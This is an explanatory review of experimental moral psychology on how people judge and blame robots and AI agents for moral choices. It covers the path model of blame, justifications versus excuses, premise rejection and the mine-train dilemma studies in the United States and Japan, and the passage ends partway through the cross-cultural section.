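# How people blame autonomous agents for moral choices, and what justifications change

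## What norms, blame and justifications are

Research on blame for autonomous agents is a branch of moral psychology. It studies how people judge robots, self-driving cars, drones and AI programs that make morally significant choices, and whether they judge these machines as they would a human who made the same choice. The field took shape in the mid-2010s, when psychologists and roboticists began to apply to machines the methods used to study blame among humans, mostly short written stories followed by questions about wrongness and blame. Most of its vocabulary also comes from research on humans, where several of the words have narrower meanings than in conversation.

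A norm is a rule that a community expects its members to follow, either a prohibition (do not lie) or an obligation (help the injured). According to Voiklis and Malle in *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, a norm differs from a goal or a habit because people take into account that enough members of the community follow the rule and that enough of them demand it of one another. Taking the same street to work every morning is a habit, since nobody will criticize a person for taking another.

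Norms can conflict. Suppose a care robot looks after Martin, who is 80 and lives alone. Martin has told the robot that he no longer takes his heart tablets, and the robot has promised to keep this secret. One night he becomes faint and confused. The robot can break its promise and tell the district nurse about the tablets, or it can keep quiet and leave Martin at risk. The norm against betraying a confidence conflicts with the norm of protecting a patient. The robot may still be able to satisfy both, for example by persuading Martin to call the nurse himself. If he refuses and no other action would satisfy both norms, the robot faces a moral dilemma, a situation in which every available action violates at least one norm.

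Philosophers often use "dilemma" in a stronger sense. In *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*, Frick describes dilemmas as situations in which an agent acts wrongly whatever she chooses, and attributes the belief that they exist to "some philosophers". The experiments need only a story in which the agent cannot follow every norm that readers recognise. Participants then judge whether the violation was wrong, so the experiments don't have to settle whether dilemmas in the stronger sense exist.

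### Four judgments about one choice

Researchers ask people four kinds of question about a case like Martin's. They ask "What should the robot do?" before the reader learns what the robot did, and the answer, called an ought judgment, shows which norm the reader ranks higher. "Is it permissible for the robot to message the nurse?" is about whether the norms allow the action, and a reader may judge both messaging and silence permissible. "Was it morally wrong that the robot messaged the nurse?" is about an act that has already taken place. "How much blame does the robot deserve for messaging the nurse?" is about the robot rather than the act, and participants usually answer it on a scale from 0 to 100.

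Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) point out in *A Theory of Blame* that a person can call something wrong without saying why, but that it would be socially unacceptable to say someone deserves blame without giving grounds. Those grounds are facts about what the agent caused, intended and could have prevented. Blame also applies to more than moral wrongs. If the robot let Martin slip while lifting him, few people would call the slip morally wrong, but they might blame the robot a good deal for it.

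Wrongness and blame respond to different information even for the same deliberate act. In the experiments in *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008), people judged wrongness mainly by what the agent believed and wanted, but their blame also depended on what the agent caused. In one story, a student named Jenny wants to burn her lab partner's hand and welds a piece of metal to do it, but the partner lets go in time. In another version, the partner lets go, then picks up a different piece of hot metal and is burned. Readers judged Jenny's behaviour about equally wrong in both versions but blamed her less when her partner was injured. Malle and colleagues suggest that the wrongness question covered only the welding, while the blame question also covered an injury that Jenny did not cause, and people seem to have averaged the two.

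Researchers disagree somewhat about how much bad luck raises blame. A meta-analysis by Robbennolt, which Malle and colleagues cite, found that the severity of an outcome correlated at only .17 with blame and .08 with judgments of responsibility, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Part of even that small effect may come from what people infer about the agent's mind, since those who learn of a terrible result may conclude that the agent was careless or malicious. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental States*, call this "backwards inference" from outcome to mind. In the invented case, a reader who learns that Martin died may think worse of the robot's silence than one who learns that he woke up well, though the robot did the same thing either way.

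Accounts differ on how much judgments of permissibility depend on the agent's state of mind. Voiklis and Malle think it matters less here, since they treat permissibility as largely a comparison of a type of action with a system of norms. Cushman groups permissibility with wrongness, as a judgment that rests mainly on the agent's beliefs and desires. So even if a study finds no difference in what people consider permissible for humans and robots, people may still blame them differently.

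A single reader's four judgments can diverge. She might think that the robot should message the nurse, but that silence would also have been permissible because Martin is an adult and it is his heart. She might also think that the message was wrong because it betrayed him, but that the robot deserves hardly any blame because it had no good option. These views are coherent. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle justify measuring blame separately by citing Williston, who argued that agents in moral dilemmas may act wrongly but should not be blamed. His opponents, including Bernard Williams and Martha Nussbaum, hold that such agents are blameworthy whatever they do.

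This list leaves out "responsible", although many studies measure how responsible people consider an agent. Malle and colleagues do not use the term in their theory because it can mean that the agent caused the event, had a duty to prevent it, intended it, qualifies for moral judgment at all, or deserves blame. A participant who calls the robot responsible for Martin's death may mean any of these.

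### The path model of blame

Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University who later ran many of the robot experiments, developed the path model with Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe to explain how an observer decides how much to blame an agent. The observer first notices an event that violates a norm, then decides whether an agent caused it. When a storm cuts Martin's telephone line, people are sorry or angry, but they have nobody to blame. To be a target of blame, the agent must also have a role to which the norm applies, and must be able to understand and remember norms and adjust its behaviour to them. People do not blame infants because they lack these abilities. If the agent meets these conditions, the observer considers whether it brought the event about intentionally.

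If an act is intentional, the observer next looks at the agent's reasons, and blame ranges from minimal, if the reasons justify the act, to maximal, if they do not. *Moral, Cognitive, and Social* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012), an earlier and simpler statement of this account, gives the example of a schoolboy who hurts another boy and gets less blame if he was defending his sister against a bully than if he was trying to provoke a fight. If an event is unintentional, the observer instead considers whether the agent should have prevented it (obligation) and could have (capacity). Capacity has a mental part, foreseeing the event, and a physical part, being able to stop it.

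Suppose that the robot messages the nurse. The violation is the disclosure, which the robot caused on purpose, with the promise on record. Blame then depends on the reason. If the robot wanted to get Martin to a doctor, blame should be slight. If it sent the same message because its manufacturer earns a fee for every alert, blame should be heavy. If the robot had deliberately kept quiet, the observer would instead see leaving Martin at risk as the violation, and the promise would be the reason. The promise is a respectable reason, but on this account graver harms need stronger justifications, and a promise is a weak one if Martin dies.

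Now suppose that the robot kept quiet because it mistook Martin's faintness for sleep. It had an obligation, because its job is to watch over him. Blame should be low if it had no way to measure his pulse, since it could not have foreseen the danger, and high if it had the readings but failed to check them. People can also blame others besides the robot. Malle and colleagues note that people blame the owner of a dog that bites a child, because the owner could have leashed it, and a manufacturer that left out the pulse sensor is in a similar position. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the unintentional path to accidents involving generative AI in the same way, asking yes-or-no questions about what the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system had each caused and could have prevented.

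Intention also separates two forms of the sacrificial dilemma, in which an agent can kill one person to save several. The usual example is a runaway train that somebody can divert onto a side track. In the side-effect version, a man is standing on that track, and the agent foresees his death but doesn't need it to save the others. In the means-end version, the others are saved only because the train hits the man and slows down. People generally find the means-end version less acceptable. Cushman and Young (2011) attribute this to intention, because people are more likely to see a harm as intended when it is a means. Writers of scenarios can blur the two versions without noticing. Scheutz and Malle rewrote a story about a mine train to make its means-end structure clear. They suspected that the earlier wording had allowed both readings, and that participants might have read it one way for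 a human and the other way for a robot.

The evidence for the path model comes largely from the laboratory that developed it and concerns human agents. Guglielmo and Malle gave participants bare reports of norm violations and let them ask whatever they wanted. When an event had no known cause, people mostly asked who or what had caused it; when an agent had caused it, whether it was intentional; and when it was intentional, what the reasons were. When the experimenters offered the information piece by piece, participants were quickest and most likely to accept the piece that the model puts next, even with two seconds to decide. Monroe and Malle tested the model's split between intentional and unintentional acts. Participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take for an accident, and rated his blame. They were slower to revise the rating when they next learned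 his reasons, which moved them to the intentional path, than when they learned whether he could have prevented it. These findings support the order of the steps but do not show how much each step contributes. Malle and colleagues concede that the model makes no quantitative predictions. It predicts more blame for the robot that acted for a fee than for the robot that acted for Martin, but not how much either would receive.

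A rival account puts blame near the start of the process. In Mark Alicke's culpable control model, observers react at once to the harm or to the kind of person involved. This reaction makes them want to blame, and they then interpret the evidence about cause, intent and foresight to support that blame. Alicke's best-known study concerns a driver who speeds home and has an accident. People saw him as more of a cause of the accident when he was hurrying to hide cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide a present for his parents. Malle and colleagues reply that people may also have thought the man with cocaine to hide was the more reckless driver, which would make their judgment reasonable, but nobody measured this inference. They also report four studies in which participants lowered their blame after mitigating news as readily as they raised it after aggravating news, which is hard to reconcile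 with a constant wish to blame. However, people who rate fictional strangers for a small fee have little to be angry about, so an urge to blame would be least visible in them.

On Alicke's account, a man who dislikes robots will blame the care robot more and find evidence to match. On the path model, his dislike should affect blame only through some particular belief, for instance that the robot could easily have foreseen the danger. A blame rating alone cannot distinguish the two accounts, so a good study has to measure the beliefs as well. Two published replies to the path model raise other issues. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, discuss cases that may be exceptions to standard models of blame. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that judgments of cause and blame may influence each other in a loop, through thoughts about what might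 have happened instead.

### Justifications, excuses and other accounts

People usually respond to blame. In one study that Malle and colleagues cite, people contested, to some degree, 95% of the complaints made against them. Responses differ in what the speaker admits. After messaging the nurse, the care robot could give Martin any of the following.

| Account | What the robot might say | What it admits | What it disputes |
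|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | "I told the nurse because your life mattered more than the secret." | That it acted, and on purpose | That the act was wrong |
| Excuse | "She should not have heard about it, but a fault sent the message before I could stop it." | That what happened was bad | That it had full control |
| Explanation | "I messaged her because your pulse had passed the limit for an alert." | That it acted | Possibly nothing |
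| Denial | "I told the nurse nothing about your tablets." | Nothing | That the event took place, or that it was the cause |
| Apology | "I broke my promise to you, and I am sorry." | The act, its wrongness and its own part in it | Nothing |

The distinction between justification and excuse goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin (1956). He wrote that in a justification we accept responsibility but deny that what we did was bad, while in an excuse we admit that it was bad but do not accept full responsibility, or any. In his example, someone who has dropped a tea tray may justify it by saying that an emotional storm was about to break out, or excuse it by saying that there was a wasp. Austin added that the two can be very close. Baron writes in *Excuses, Excuses* that both clear people of blame, but that it has proven difficult to agree on how they differ.

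The path model defines justifications and excuses more mechanically, by the step in the blame process that each one challenges. A justification gives socially acceptable reasons for an intentional act, while an excuse gives causes of an unintentional event that the agent could not have prevented. A driver who has hit another car offers a justification if he says he was avoiding a little girl in the crosswalk, and an excuse if he says the other car was in his blind spot. Saying "I didn't mean to" helps less than people hope, because it only moves the listener to the path for unintentional events, where he will ask whether the driver should and could have been more careful. The path model and Austin's test sometimes classify the same plea differently. A man who commits a crime because someone threatens his life acts intentionally, so Malle and colleagues call his plea a justification, on the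 grounds that any reasonable person would have done the same. By Austin's test it looks more like an excuse, if the man grants that the crime was bad and says only that he had no real choice.

Explanations can be mistaken for justifications. The sentence about Martin's pulse explains why the robot acted without claiming that it acted well. Martin may still hear it as a justification, because he supplies the missing norm himself (someone with a dangerous pulse should get help). An experiment that compares explanations with justifications therefore has to word them so that only the justification names the value at stake, and check that readers noticed the difference.

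In a form of denial that suits machines unusually well, the robot might say that it is only a program and that programs cannot make promises. Malle and colleagues observe that a human who pleads incapacity can escape blame altogether but loses standing in the community. That loss may seem small for a robot, though a patient who believes the plea has little reason to confide in the robot again. An apology, by contrast, contests none of the steps that lead to blame and is meant to repair the relationship once the blame is in place. Experiments are needed to show whether any of these statements lowers the blame that people assign to a machine.

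### How a scenario experiment works

The typical experiment changes one thing in a story and keeps every other word the same. Half of the participants might read that a care robot broke its promise to Martin, and the other half that a human carer did. The experiment might also vary the decision, so that some participants read that the agent told the nurse and others that it kept quiet. The researcher assigns people to versions at random, so with enough people the groups will be similar, on average, in age, temperament and opinions about technology. If the groups' ratings then differ, the most likely cause is the change in the story. In a between-subjects design each person sees one version, while in a within-subjects design the same person judges several.

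Scheutz and Malle recruited 199 people, a typical number for such studies, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them 60 cents for six minutes. Participants read about "a repairman" or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", marked the decision as morally wrong or not, rated blame on a slider from 0 to 100, and typed a reason after each answer. Such studies report percentages or average ratings, and often a standardised effect size such as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

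Random assignment makes the comparison between the two texts valid, but readers may still imagine differences beyond the kind of agent. People fill the gaps in a short story with whatever seems likely, and Malle and colleagues call participants in such studies "inferentially hyperactive". A reader may assume that the robot in Martin's flat calculates risks exactly, that it has already alerted a call centre, or that a company is listening in, but assume none of this about a human carer. Readers could then blame the two differently because of those assumptions, even while applying the same moral standard to both.

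Small features of a study's procedure also affect moral judgments. After their first scenario, Scheutz and Malle's participants judged the other agent in the same situation. Among those who judged the human first, 14% thought it was wrong of him not to act, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot that did not act. Scheutz and Malle speculate that the robot led participants to hold the human to a higher standard. They also noticed that their new story, unlike the older version, stressed lives that "can be saved", so both the framing and the structure of the dilemma had changed. Such problems also arise in studies of humans. In a study by Nadler of human wrongdoers, the agent's bad character raised blame when each participant read about one agent, but not when participants could compare two.

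Other limits come from the setting. Nobody is hurt, nobody has to live with the robot afterwards, and a slider rating poorly captures the blame people express in ordinary life through words, tone and how they treat each other. Online samples are more varied than the student samples of older psychology, but they still consist of people who take surveys for money, often all from one country. Average ratings show what people think of a machine's choice, but no number of participants can settle whether they are right.

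The method also relies on participants accepting that the machine made a decision. A participant who believes that a robot merely executes its program can still set the blame slider to 0, or to 80 with the programmers in mind, and the number alone doesn't show what the participant meant. The main protection is the typed reasons, where participants can say that the question makes no sense to them.

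## Whether people blame machines at all

In the path model, people can blame a machine only if it seems able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them. Bigman, Waytz and colleagues, in *Holding Robots Responsible* (2019), expect people to look for more than this, namely awareness of the situation, intentions and free will. They also expect judgments to depend on how human the robot seems and how much harm it could do. The dominant philosophical accounts are stricter still. According to *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversee drones, they hold that only humans with the abilities of a typical adult can be moral agents, which excludes very young children, animals and computers.

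In their review of this research, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) call machines moral agents, but say they have nothing to contribute to the philosophical debate about whether machines can be moral agents. The experiments show what participants believe, and many believe that blaming a machine makes no sense.

### How many people refuse

The best figures on premise rejection, the refusal to treat a machine as something that can make a moral decision, come from *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017). Participants read about an AI, an autonomous drone or a human pilot who had to decide whether to launch a missile strike on suicide bombers although a child might die. They rated how much blame the agent deserved, then typed their reasons for the rating. Coders picked out the answers that denied the machine moral agency, typically by saying that it has no moral compass or free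 will, that it is only a machine, or that the programmers are to blame.

In the 2017 paper, 72% of participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, and 51% about the drone. The exact shares who refused were 27.5% for the AI and 48.6% for the drone, according to Malle's 2019 lecture slides, *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*.

Malle reports that 33.5% of participants in the mine-train dilemma denied that the robot was a moral agent, so about two thirds accepted that it was one. Overall, he puts the share of people who see artificial agents as proper targets of blame at 50 to 75%.

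The gap between the AI and the drone is odd, because the drone in the story was also fully autonomous and had "a state-of-the-art Artificial Intelligence (AI) decision system on board". Perhaps the word "drone" made people think of an aircraft that somebody steers from the ground. Since such a small change of wording made a difference of 20 points, no single percentage can describe how many people are willing to blame machines.

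The coding probably also overstates acceptance of the premise, because it finds only the people who volunteered an objection. Someone who typed "it killed a child" counts as accepting the premise, whatever he thinks about machines. The coding also combines two different objections. One is that the machine cannot be blamed because it has no free will, and the other is that the programmers should be blamed instead.

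### What leaving them out does to the average

Participants who reject the premise have little reason to blame the machine, so the result can depend on whether researchers count them. Suppose that 100 people give a human pilot an average blame rating of 50. Another 100 rate the AI, of whom 70 accept the premise and give it 60 each, while 30 reject it and give it 10 each. If the researchers leave out the 30, the AI's average is 60, 10 points above the pilot's. If they keep everyone, it is (70 × 60 + 30 × 10) / 100 = 45, 5 points below. Now suppose that the drone gets the same ratings from each group, but that half of its 100 participants reject the premise. Its average over everyone is 35, 10 points below the AI's, even though participants who accept the premise blame the two equally.

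Both averages are legitimate. The higher one measures how severely people judge a machine if they think it can be judged, and the lower one measures how much blame it would get from the public as a whole. A study that reports only one of them, without the share of refusals, is hard to interpret. For example, *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared blame for humans, AI agents and corporations. According to the summary in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), its 513 participants blamed the AI less than the others when a risky decision led to harm. An average like that could mean that most people blamed the AI somewhat less, or that a minority did not blame it at all.

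Excluding participants can also bias the comparison between machines and humans. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but hardly anyone has a reason to reject the premise for a human pilot, so nearly all the people removed come from the machine groups. If people who are sceptical about machines are also gentler judges in general, those who remain in the machine groups will be harsher than the pilot's judges, and the machine will seem to attract more blame. This bias is smaller in comparisons between two choices by the same machine, provided people reject the premise about equally often for both.

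### The mind that people see in a machine

Psychologists divide the mental capacities people perceive in others into agency (thinking, planning and acting on intentions) and experience (feeling pain and emotions such as fear). Bigman and Gray used this distinction in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018) to explain why people object to machines that decide about human lives. They ran nine studies with online participants from the United States and Canada. In most of the studies, each participant read about either a human or a computer and rated, from 1 to 5, how permissible it was for that agent to make the decision.

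Participants rated life-and-death driving decisions at 4.33 for a human driver and 2.80 for a computer program, a very large difference (*d* = 1.60). For parole decisions, the ratings were 3.42 for a committee and 1.80 for a supercomputer called CompNet. In a story about risky surgery on an injured child, people preferred the doctor to the computer when the child died (2.81 against 1.91). People in another study had the same preference when the child recovered completely (3.43 against 2.71), so bad results did not explain the aversion to machines deciding.

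Participants rated CompNet 2.73 for agency and only 1.20 for experience, while they rated the committee 3.88 and 3.70. When Bigman and Gray took these ratings into account, the difference in permissibility shrank by more than half for parole, and no reliable difference remained for surgery. But this does not prove that low ratings of mind cause the aversion, since people who dislike the idea of a computer on a parole board may also be reluctant to credit it with a mind. When Bigman and Gray gave the medical computer an emotional voice, ratings of its experience rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility hardly changed (2.29 to 2.43).

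When participants chose between a doctor and a computer that were both right 75% of the time, 7% chose the computer, but 72% did when the computer was right 95% of the time. When each participant rated only one of them, the higher success rate made no reliable difference. In a separate study where participants could also choose a doctor who took the computer's advice, 64 out of 100 chose that option, and only 4 wanted the computer to decide alone.

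All of these ratings concern whether people would let a machine make a decision, which is a poor guide to how much they would blame it for a bad one. Most people would not let a nine-year-old drive or a drunk surgeon operate, but if someone got hurt, they would blame the surgeon a great deal and the child only a little. People who don't want a computer on a parole board might likewise blame it a lot or a little for a bad decision.

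Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, asked about wrongness, which is closer to blame. César Hidalgo and others had concluded from more than 80 randomised experiments that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether perceived mind explains this difference. They used 625 valid responses from people in the UK, who read about "Alice", described either as a human or as one of four machines with high or low agency and high or low experience. Each participant then read nine short stories about Alice. In one, she swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian. In another, she sells song lyrics she has plagiarised. Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each act was.

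From these ratings the researchers estimated how wrongness (*W*) depends on harm (*H*) and intention (*I*), with each on a scale from 0 to 1. For the human Alice the result was

*W* = 0.161 + 0.204*H* + 0.372*I* + 0.226*HI*

For a machine with low agency, the equation was *W* = 0.198 + 0.38*H* + 0.222*I*. For one with high agency, it was *W* = 0.198 + 0.215*H* + 0.222*I* + 0.310*HI*. The *HI* term, which appears only in the second equation, means that harm counts for more if it is intended.

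| Alice is | Wrongness of a serious accident (*H* = 0.8, *I* = 0) | Wrongness of a serious deliberate harm (*H* = 0.8, *I* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| a human | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| a machine with high agency | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| a machine with low agency | 0.50 | 0.68 |

People judge a human's deliberate harm to be more than twice as wrong as an accidental one. For the low-agency machine, wrongness rises by only about a third, and people judge its accident much more harshly than the human's. Judgments of the high-agency machine are close to those of the human in both cases. Descriptions of what the machine could feel had no effect that held in both versions of the analysis, so the equations omit experience. These results support Hidalgo's claim and suggest that it holds because people who see few intentions in a machine judge it mostly by the damage.

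However, the equation accounts for 51% of the variation in judgments of the human, Alice, but 27% for the machines, so perceived harm and intention do not explain much of what people thought about the machines. Some of the unexplained variation may come from premise rejection, which cannot be detected from ratings alone.

Dawtry and Callan (2023), in *Hazardous machinery*, measured blame directly. They used accidents because most robots that injure people have not made a dramatic choice. In one story, a metal rod that a machine is moving along a production line impales a worker's shoulder. Participants read otherwise identical versions about either "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine". In two studies, with 145 and 143 people, the word "robot" raised ratings of both agency and blame by about 0.3 on a seven-point scale. The second study also measured experience, which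 was rated close to the bottom of the scale under either label.

Their third study, with 282 people, varied agency directly. Participants read about an armed military robot with either more or less sophisticated sensors, planning and independence, and then about a raid in which it fired and a girl died. The more capable robot got more blame (3.53 against 2.95, *d* = 0.33), but both averages were below the scale's midpoint of 4, so the average participant did not agree that either robot was to blame. Participants blamed the commanding officer and the operator much more, at around 5, whichever robot was involved.

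So people do blame a machine more when they perceive more agency in it, although the effect is small. Harmful behaviour may also change how much agency they perceive. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020) reports experiments in which harmful behaviour made robots seem less human-minded. If that is right, an accident may lower perceived agency, and with it blame, and studies that measure agency only after the accident may underestimate how much people saw in the machine before it.

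### Blaming the machine or its makers

A participant who gives the military robot a 5 for blame may mean what she would mean about a soldier, that it did something wrong without a good enough reason. Or she may be thinking of the company that built it, as people do when they say "the bank cheated me" and mean some of its staff. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) considers both possibilities and finds some support for the second, since participants gave similar blame to the car, its company and its programmer. She may also not be criticising anyone, just as people can blame a forest fire for driving residents from their homes without thinking that anybody deserves punishment.

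Stuart and Kneer included corporations because corporations seemed a middle ground between humans and machines. People sincerely criticise corporations even though corporations have no feelings, which suggests that sincere blame doesn't require a target that can feel. A participant who rates a robot as having almost no capacity for experience could therefore still be sincerely criticising it.

If people who blame a robot are really blaming the people around it, participants in Dawtry and Callan's military robot study who blamed the robot more should also have blamed the operator more. But blame for the robot had almost no correlation with blame for the operator (.003) and a slightly negative one with blame for the officer (−.16). This is only weak evidence against the proxy reading, because Dawtry and Callan did not ask about the manufacturer, the person participants would most likely mean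 when they blamed a robot.

The researchers measured blame with two statements, that the target was "morally responsible" and that it was "blameworthy". Answers to the two were closely correlated for the officer and the operator (.79 and .80), but less so for the robot (.44). Many participants must have agreed with one statement about the robot much more than the other, which suggests that some were using at least one of these words loosely.

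To test whether people blame the robot itself or are really blaming its manufacturer, a study could have half of the participants rate only the robot and the other half rate both. If the robot gets less blame in the second group, that would suggest some of the blame in the first group was meant for the manufacturer. But some people might lower the robot's rating only because they treat the ratings as shares of a fixed total, so it would be better to vary the facts as well. In one version, the robot fails to use a sensor that would have shown the girl, and in another, the manufacturer skips a safety test. Blame for the robot should rise mainly in the first version if people blame the robot itself, and mainly in the second if they are really blaming the manufacturer.

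Questions about punishment can also help show whether people blame the machine or its makers. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) describes a survey in which participants judged whether punishing an AI program or robot would serve reform, deterrence or retribution, and then rated how aware the agent was. A participant who thinks the robot was aware and could reform is treating it as an offender, while one who wants punishment only so that other companies take more care is probably thinking of its makers.

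People normally express blame to whoever they are blaming, and behaviour is harder to fake than a rating. The University of Washington release *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which 40 undergraduates played a scavenger hunt with Robovie, a humanlike robot that a researcher secretly controlled. Robovie made a mistake in the game, and the release includes a photograph of a participant arguing with it. People swear at printers but rarely argue with them, and arguing only makes sense if the listener could accept the argument.

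The counts of premise rejection date from 2017 to 2019, before most people had used a chatbot that can discuss its own choices. Repeating the coding with a language model as the agent would show whether premise rejection has become rarer. It may have, since participants who supervised a simulated AI and its recommendations in the 2026 drone study gave answers suggesting that they treated the AI as a moral agent. *Don't blame me* warns that overseers who see the AI that way may wrongly assume that it has already taken moral considerations into account.

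## Blame for a sacrifice and for a refusal to sacrifice

Researchers comparing blame for humans and robots have most often used a story set in a coal mine. A repairman, or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", is inspecting the rail system and notices four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train stays on its track, it will hit a wall and kill all four. The agent can switch it onto a side rail, where it will slow down but kill a miner who is working there in a headset that blocks the noise of a power tool. Some participants read that the agent switched the train, and others that it did not. Below, an agent "acts" if it kills the one miner to save the four.

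Malle, Scheutz and colleagues introduced the mine story in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015) because people can picture a mine more easily than the usual runaway trolley, and because a robot can replace the repairman without changing the rest of the plot. The story does not mention the robot's builders, but a 2026 version adds its engineers.

### The claim of different norms

The 2015 paper reports two online experiments with 316 people in total. In the second, participants gave the human an average of 60 points of blame for acting and 12 for not acting. They gave the robot 40 for acting and 29 for not acting. Acting therefore raised blame by 48 points for the human and 11 for the robot, and this 37-point difference is the original form of the human-robot asymmetry. For the human, 49% of participants thought acting was wrong and 15% thought not acting was wrong. For the robot,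 the figures were 13% and 30%.

Malle and colleagues concluded that people expect a robot to make the sacrifice more than they expect a human to, and wrote in their subtitle that people "apply different moral norms" to the two. The blame ratings fit that claim less well than the wrongness judgments do. If participants had held the robot to a norm of saving the greater number, they should have blamed it more for letting four people die than for killing one, but their blame was 11 points higher when it killed one.

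Participants in the first experiment judged whether the act was permissible before they learned what the agent did, and this was the question closest to asking about norms. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) reexamined those answers, from 127 people, in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* and found that 73.5% had thought it permissible for the robot to switch the train, against 65.4% for the human. If people judged the two agents alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 36% of the time (*p* = .36). The evidence for different norms was therefore weak from the beginning, and the claim depended mostly on judgments of wrongness and blame.

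### Pictures, wording and a failed replication

In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz next added drawings to the story to study what kind of robot participants had in mind. The four agents were a human, a humanlike robot, a machine-like robot, and an AI built into a stationary console. The text about the two robots was identical, so only the drawings could make people judge them differently.

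In the first of three experiments, 633 participants gave the human 47.9 points of blame for acting and 27.8 for not acting. They gave the machine-like robot 24.0 for acting and 31.4 for not acting, so this time the robot got more blame for letting the four miners die. They judged the humanlike robot and the AI roughly as they judged the human, blaming them more for acting. Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that people more readily accept the sacrifice of one for many when a robot makes it, but only if the robot looks like a machine.

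Two things weaken this conclusion. When the researchers compared the two robots directly, the difference was not reliable (*p* = .11). One robot differed from the human and the other did not clearly differ from him, but that does not show that the robots differed from each other. The AI also looked less like a person than either robot did, yet its blame followed the same pattern as the human's. The researchers wrote that they had no ready explanation for this, and suggested that most people have no settled picture of an "AI" to judge it by.

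The second experiment, with 941 participants, did not replicate the first. People blamed every agent more for acting than for not acting, by 18.1 points for the human and 13.4 for the machine-like robot, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

In the third experiment, 423 people read a different version in which the agent can open a chute and drop a heavy cart onto the tracks to slow the train. Those who read the text without a picture gave the human 53.0 points of blame for acting and 22.3 for not acting, and gave the robot 26.4 for either choice. The paper reports *p* = .031 for this asymmetry, from a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the predicted direction. The more usual two-sided value would be about .06. With pictures, the asymmetry between the human and the machine-like robot had a two-sided value of .08. Each result alone is weak evidence, but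 both are in the same direction as the 2015 result.

The difference in wrongness judgments disappeared. In the third experiment, 25% thought the human was wrong to act and 20% thought he was wrong not to, compared with 18% and 24% for the machine-like robot. These differences slightly resemble the 2015 pattern but are well within the range of chance. Malle and Scheutz added that their laboratory's other recent studies usually no longer showed an asymmetry in wrongness, or showed only a weak one.

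They also found that changing a few words could remove the asymmetry in blame. Half of the participants in the first experiment read that the agent had to decide whether to "direct the train toward the single miner", while the other half read about switching it onto the side rail. Among those who read about the miner, the difference between the human and the machine-like robot disappeared. The facts were the same in both versions, but mentioning the miner made the victim harder to overlook.

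Blame in these experiments was also a poor guide to trust. Participants considered agents more trustworthy, reliable, intelligent and likable if the agents acted than if they did not. They blamed the repairman more if he switched the train, but they also trusted him more.

### When the death is the means

In Scheutz and Malle's means-end version, the train slows down because it hits the miner. They expected people to accept this less readily, and wanted to know whether people would still judge the robot differently from a human.

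The researchers found no difference in how participants judged the human and the robot. On average, participants gave 41.6 points of blame for acting and 21.5 for not acting. Of the participants, 36% thought it wrong to act and 16% thought it wrong not to. The researchers first interpreted this to mean that people treat humans and robots alike when the killing is instrumental, but differently when the death is a side effect.

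The new story also described the agent's decision as whether to "direct the train toward the single miner". The same phrase had erased the asymmetry in the 2016 experiment, even though the death there was still a side effect. The equal treatment of human and robot may therefore come from the wording and have nothing to do with means and ends. Scheutz and Malle raised other possible causes, but not this one.

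The experiment was also too small to detect the asymmetry reliably. Scheutz and Malle later estimated the asymmetry's average size at *d* = 0.25, based on a series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans. By the usual calculation, an experiment with 199 people would detect an effect of that size only about four times in ten, so failing to find it here is only weak evidence against it.

The order in which participants judged the two agents changed their view of the robot as well as their view of the human. Of those who judged the robot first, 33% thought it was wrong for it to act, compared with 24% of those who had first judged a human who acted. The judgments therefore cannot be fixed standards for each kind of agent. Scheutz and Malle speculate that people who see only a robot think about whether the decision was right, while those who have just judged a human think about whether a robot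 can be culpable at all.

### Japan and the United States

Until 2021, almost all participants in this line of research were American. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes an earlier study by Komatsu in which neither the kind of agent nor its choice affected how wrong people thought the decision was. The study used a translation of the American story, but its methods differed too much from those of the American studies for a direct comparison. Komatsu and colleagues therefore planned two larger experiments.

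The researchers predicted that norms would vary between the countries but blame would not. They argued that norms are products of a culture, while blame depends on working out causes and intentions, which people everywhere do in much the same way. They expected a difference in Japan in particular because people there tend to keep the same relationships for life, which may make it less acceptable to sacrifice somebody. They expected this to matter less if a robot makes the sacrifice.

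In the first experiment, 503 Japanese adults read the switch story. They thought acting was more permissible for the robot (64.7%) than for the human (54.8%). They blamed the two about equally for acting (36.3 for the robot and 38.3 for the human) but blamed the robot more for not acting (30.4 compared with 22.0).

The second experiment used the chute story in both countries. A miner is working behind the cart and falls to his death with it. His death is more graphic than the one in the switch story, but it is still a side effect because the cart, not the miner, stops the train. After excluding people who refused to judge a robot, the researchers had 712 Japanese students and 422 American online workers.

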